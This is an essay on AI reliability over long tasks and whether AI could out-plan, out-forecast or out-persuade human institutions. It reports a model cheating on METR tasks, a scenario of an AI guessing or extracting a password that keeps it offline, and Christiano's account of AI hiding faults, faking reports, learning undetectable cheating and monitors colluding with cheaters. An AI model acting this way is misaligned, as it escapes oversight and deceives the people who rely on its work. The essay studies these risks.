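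Voting depends on errors being independent, and some were not. The program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were often wrong in the same way. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The method also needs someone to divide the task into small steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important problem can be divided this way.

Voting was much less effective on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that models got most moves right almost every time but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right move and a 60 per cent chance of choosing one particular wrong move. Extra votes then make the wrong result more likely, because the right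 move wins 23 per cent of the time when a lead of three is required and only 2 per cent of the time when a lead of ten is required.

When the votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's solution has the model predict eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the one before it, and the program compares the overlapping predictions. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to trouble soon afterwards, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side (195 moves), while single-step requests failed beyond 11. Different models also struggled with different moves, so a mixture of models might do better than copies of one.

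### Measuring the length of real tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR runs each model six times on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. Each task is a coherent project, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. In METR's original study, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

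The test can no longer reliably measure the newest models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

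Older results from GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, are more informative about why models fail. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, its success rate would be similar across tasks of similar length. The tasks it always failed probably needed something it could not do, and repeating them would not have helped.

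Much longer projects are possible when a computer can check the work. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes how Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 other AI agents for eight days to write an operating system from scratch. The agents tested and reviewed the code as they went, and the finished system starts up on a laptop and can use its disk, keyboard and network. We can't calculate a success rate from a single project, but an agent that could not recover from mistakes would have had almost no chance of finishing this one.

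### Branches or reliability?

The main obstacle for 2025 models on the Tower of Hanoi was reliability. They knew the strategy, which leaves only one correct move at each step, so they did not have to search among alternatives. The million-step run succeeded by repeating and comparing small steps, without better planning.

In Apple's river-crossing tests, models failed after about four moves on a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. The solution is too short for tiny errors to accumulate, and the puzzle has few possibilities to search, so neither explanation fits. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

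By late 2026, poor judgement seems to be a bigger problem than simple errors. One Useful Thing finds that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. An agent that misunderstands the goal can fail even if it carries out every step correctly.

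Automatic tests can miss such failures. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Its time-horizon tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria, which most jobs lack. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

Faster search and more retries would not necessarily fix poor judgement. If copies of a model all make the same mistake about the goal, a vote among them will produce that mistake too, as happened with the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping.

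## Out-planning human institutions

In the most extreme stories about a superintelligent strategist, an AI makes a remark that slightly changes its operator's tone in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such plans ridiculous, because some event in the chain will depend on a chaotic system that no mind can predict.

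Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could out-plan companies and governments is more modest. Such an AI could revise its plan as events unfolded, so one surprise would not ruin the plan.

### Humans with AI tools

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would have much advantage at long-term strategy, though they accept that it may come to process information far better than any human and that someone may build an AI that carries out plans lasting years. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out, as with maximising a company's value over ten years.

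They argue that extra skill helps less as the horizon lengthens. Suppose forecasts of an event's probability are scored by squared error, so that lower scores are better. If present conditions almost settle the outcome, and the best possible forecast is 99 per cent, someone who says 60 per cent scores on average (0.99 − 0.60)², or about 0.15, worse than a perfect forecaster. If so much could still happen that the best possible forecast is 70 per cent, the same person scores only (0.70 − 0.60)², or 0.01, worse, and even unlimited intelligence could not beat them by more than that on average.

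Barak and Edelman also think people compare AI with the wrong rival, because a scheming AI would face humans who have powerful short-term AI of their own. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another with AI in every job. In the first, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive could understand why. In the second, the AI chief executive might prefer a strategy that only an enormous tree of moves and replies could justify, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen. Barak and Edelman expect chance events to make such strategies far less useful in business than in chess, and doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly. They add that checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, so people can often check plans they could never have found.

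A reader objected that an AI needs only one long plan that works, while the essay has to cast doubt on all of them. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less when a system is hard to predict, but points out that Barak and Edelman have not shown that the benefit is close to zero. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can also be very hard to find, so reaching the limit on performance may take great skill even when that limit is low.

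### The intelligence of chief executives

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched to the men's later jobs:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
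| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The average score for chief executives of large companies is higher than the scores of about 80 per cent of Swedish men, and the average for doctors is higher than those of about 88 per cent. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

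This depends on which jobs count as long-term. Another reader pointed out that scientists follow plans lasting decades. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. But many executives concentrate on the next quarter, and many politicians on the next election. The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Barak and Edelman treat dealing with more people as part of what makes a job long-term, so their argument does not predict higher scores at larger companies.

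A bigger problem is that companies choose leaders for several qualities at once. Suppose that 16 independent traits, including intelligence, matter equally, and that companies choose the man with the highest total out of every 1,000. The chosen men would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.37/√16, or 0.84, on each trait. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure, although in this model extra intelligence never stops being useful. An AI that was average on the other 15 traits but 20 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would have a higher total than all but about one man in 3.5 million.

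The model is not evidence that such an AI would be a brilliant executive, because the same scores are also consistent with intelligence no longer helping beyond three standard deviations above the mean. The scores reflect how companies select people, and no person has had the kind of intelligence such an AI would have.

American executives look more exceptional. In *The path and performance of a company leader*, Wai and Rindermann (2015) studied the heads of Fortune 500 companies at four dates from 1996 to 2014. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015), between 37.5 and 41 per cent had attended an elite school and so were probably in the top 1 per cent for cognitive ability. But elite schools also select for wealth and ambition, so attendance is only a rough measure of that ability.

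Within the human range, more ability seems to keep helping with some kinds of work. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a 50-year study of exceptionally talented young people. Among those with ability found in one person in 10,000, 19 per cent later earned patents. The figure was 7.5 per cent for the top quarter of the top 1 per cent, 3.8 per cent for the bottom quarter of that 1 per cent, and about 1 per cent for the general population. But Barak and Edelman could accept all of this, because inventions are short-term products in their sense.

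### How far ahead people can forecast

Forecasting contests measure long-range judgement more directly. Sotala reviews the Good Judgment Project, in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked volunteers for the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile launch or a Greek exit from the European Union. The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50–50 scores 0.5. In the first year the most accurate participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A forecaster would score about 0.25 by always giving 65 per cent to the outcome that occurred, and 0.37 by always giving it 57 per cent.

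The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala takes this as a sign that large gains in foresight may not require exponentially more computation.

However, the gains have only been shown over short periods. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that people can predict geopolitical events with reasonable accuracy up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could predict much of what follows them, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would comply.

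Part of the difficulty may be a lack of practice. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out. An AI could practise on huge numbers of past events and follow many possible causes at once, while people's mental simulations usually involve about three. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and concludes that the limits on prediction are real but that nothing suggests humans are close to them. The argument is convincing for predictions about the next year or so. For events five years away, nobody knows how much of the failure comes from human weakness and how much from the events being unpredictable.

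### AI against expert forecasters

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

Six months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a test made up of questions whose answers are not yet known. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50–50 scores 0.25. The gap is roughly the difference between always giving the right outcome a 72 per cent probability and always giving it 68 per cent. The institute estimated that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. In a contest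 on the forecasting site Metaculus that summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

Those systems are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now. The results fit the prediction so far, because they show AI matching experts without meaningfully outperforming them. But the trend gives little reason to expect AI to stop at the level of the best humans. If it did, the most likely explanation would be that both were near the limit of what is possible on such questions.

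### Guessing a stranger's password

titotal gives an example in which the ceiling is plainly information. An employee of an AI company chats with a new model for a week. The employee has also set a password of up to ten characters that keeps the model off the internet. Could the model work out the password from the chat and get it right on the first guess?

titotal puts the number of possible passwords at about 10¹⁴. It is larger, because capital letters, small letters and digits allow 62¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁷, passwords of exactly ten characters. If a random generator chose the password, nothing in the chat depends on it. Every possibility is then as likely after the chat as before it, and a superintelligence with unlimited computing power has the same chance as a child.

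People usually choose bad passwords, which makes the AI's task much easier. Of the 32 million or so passwords that hackers stole from the company RockYou in 2009, nearly 1 per cent were "123456". An AI that knew such statistics could raise its chance of guessing correctly from one in 10¹⁸ to perhaps one in 100 without reading the chat. The chat would add clues about the employee's language, age and interests, but it is very unlikely to contain enough to single out one password.

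titotal then supposes that the AI finds a note saying the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The cat came from someone whom the employee's parents met once, 20 years ago, and who had already named it. To deduce the name, the AI would need to know how that stranger named cats, and the employee's way of writing reveals almost nothing about that.

In titotal's example, though, the AI is taking part in the conversation, so it could ask about the cat. Many people would happily tell a friendly chatbot the name of a childhood pet. The information limit applies to what the AI can deduce from the words it already has, and it is much weaker for an AI that can ask questions, search records or trick someone into typing the password.

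### Slow trends and repeated bets

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. Many chaotic systems, such as the weather, stay within fixed bounds and eventually lose all trace of their starting state. Wealth and technology are far from any such bounds and have kept growing over long periods. They change slowly enough for an AI to plan around them for decades, even if it cannot predict next year's news.

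Barak replied that the predictable part of such a process usually follows a simple rule, which people can use too. A more complicated rule mostly fits noise. This is a good answer as far as forecasting goes, because extending a growth trend takes little intelligence.

But an AI doesn't need a better forecast of the trend to benefit from it. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 12 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent, the first will be about 43 per cent larger after 20 years. It only has to make slightly better decisions each year, without knowing in the first year what the twentieth will be like.

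Similarly, under the squared penalty in the earlier example, saying 60 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. Yet if the market price of a bet reflects the 60 per cent estimate, someone who knows the true figure can pay 60 pence for a 70 per cent chance of winning £1. The expected profit is 10 pence, or 17 per cent of the stake. After 100 independent bets like this, the chance of an overall loss is only about 1 per cent. Poker and war can reward skill in this way, according to a paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that Sotala describes. Good moves reliably improve the odds even though no single result is certain.

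Repetition helps less when the bets depend on one another or when one loss is ruinous. A general who loses the army in the first battle gets no benefit from a slight advantage in the next 99. Bets this favourable would also be harder to find if rivals had their own AI.

### Speed, copies and spare options

An AI could also beat an institution without predicting any further ahead, because frequent corrections can replace long predictions, as with the pinball player who keeps nudging the ball. Suppose the error in a company's plan doubles every month. If managers correct it once a quarter, it grows eightfold between corrections, whereas it grows by about 2 per cent if an AI corrects it daily.

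Running many copies gives an AI a better view of the present. A separate copy could watch each competitor, supplier and proposed law, and the copies could share what they found, though they may all miss the same things. An executive with AI advisers could get the same reports, but if 1,000 copies each made ten proposals a day, no human could check them all. The company would have to act on proposals that no human had read or fall behind a rival that did. This weakens Barak and Edelman's comparison, since their human chief executive is supposed to understand and approve the plans.

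Keeping options open can be worth more than foresight. Suppose a company must choose between two factory sites, one of which will earn £100 million and the other nothing. A forecaster who is right 70 per cent of the time earns £70 million on average. A rival who spends £20 million to keep both sites ready, and chooses once demand is clear, earns £80 million every time. Money, computing power and allies are useful in nearly any future, so an AI could collect them without knowing what it would later need them for.

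Large companies and governments already have these advantages over individuals, and they start with the money, factories and legal authority that an AI would have to acquire. Some delays would slow both sides equally, since an AI that decides in a second still has to wait months for a court ruling and years for a power station.

### Persuasion

Many long-term plans depend on getting people to cooperate. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with this, because an adult can fail to persuade a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. Their critics replied that a dog cannot follow an argument, and that people get dogs to do remarkable things through years of training. The comparison is weak when the people being persuaded are adults, who understand arguments and can change their minds because of them.

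A superintelligence might try to manipulate a person by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that works best. AI Impacts argues that these tests would be unreliable, because chaotic activity in networks of neurons can make the copy's behaviour diverge from the person's in less than a second. It suggests that the upper limit on persuasion may be fairly low.

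AI has since outperformed the best humans in some tests of persuasion without simulating anyone's brain. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike a canvasser, a program can also hold as many conversations at once as its owner can pay for.

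Slow, hidden persuasion has been much less effective than open persuasion. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert approach is closer to the patient manipulation in stories about AI takeover, so its failure is some evidence against them. But this result covers only one policy, and a superintelligence might find much better methods. A one-point shift across a whole electorate could also decide a very close election.

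These results are stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than the forecasting results are. AI has clearly outperformed trained people at persuasion. But the prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. A person who gives to charity loses money but may be glad they gave. Changing someone's view of an economic policy is also very different from talking an engineer into disabling a safety system.

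### Losing control without a long plan

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, wrote the most detailed reply to Barak and Edelman. He shared their scepticism that an AI would outwit humanity through intricate plans, but thought people could lose control of AI even if it didn't.

Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for how well the software seems to work in its first hour. The AI can earn the reward by writing good code, or by hiding faults and faking users' reports. If the company discovers some of the cheating weeks later, it can train the AI not to do it again. The AI may then learn to be honest, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will ever catch. If it learns to cheat undetected, it has acquired a long-term goal, even though the company only wanted code and the AI may be no better than a human at long-range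 planning. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

This also affects the humans assisted by short-term AI, on whom Barak and Edelman's argument relies. If the AI systems that guard against cheating have learned the same habits, they may help the cheaters. Kosoy added that a task such as "prevent hacking" is hard to specify precisely enough for a short-term AI to do what people mean. Barak thought hacking was a poor example, because security experts already catalogue flaws and anyone can test whether an attack works.

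Edelman doubted that cheating could stay hidden for long. Some of the damage would reach the company that used the AI, so the company would have the same reason to act as it has with a dishonest employee. Another participant compared the problem to the overuse of antibiotics, where a quick fix suits each user but makes the eventual problem worse. Each company would train away the cheating it could see, which might leave only cheating that escaped detection.

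How this turns out depends mostly on how well people can detect cheating, and very little on whether an AI can foresee events years ahead. An AI would escape control this way by passing one check after another, which is a short-term skill under Barak and Edelman's definition.
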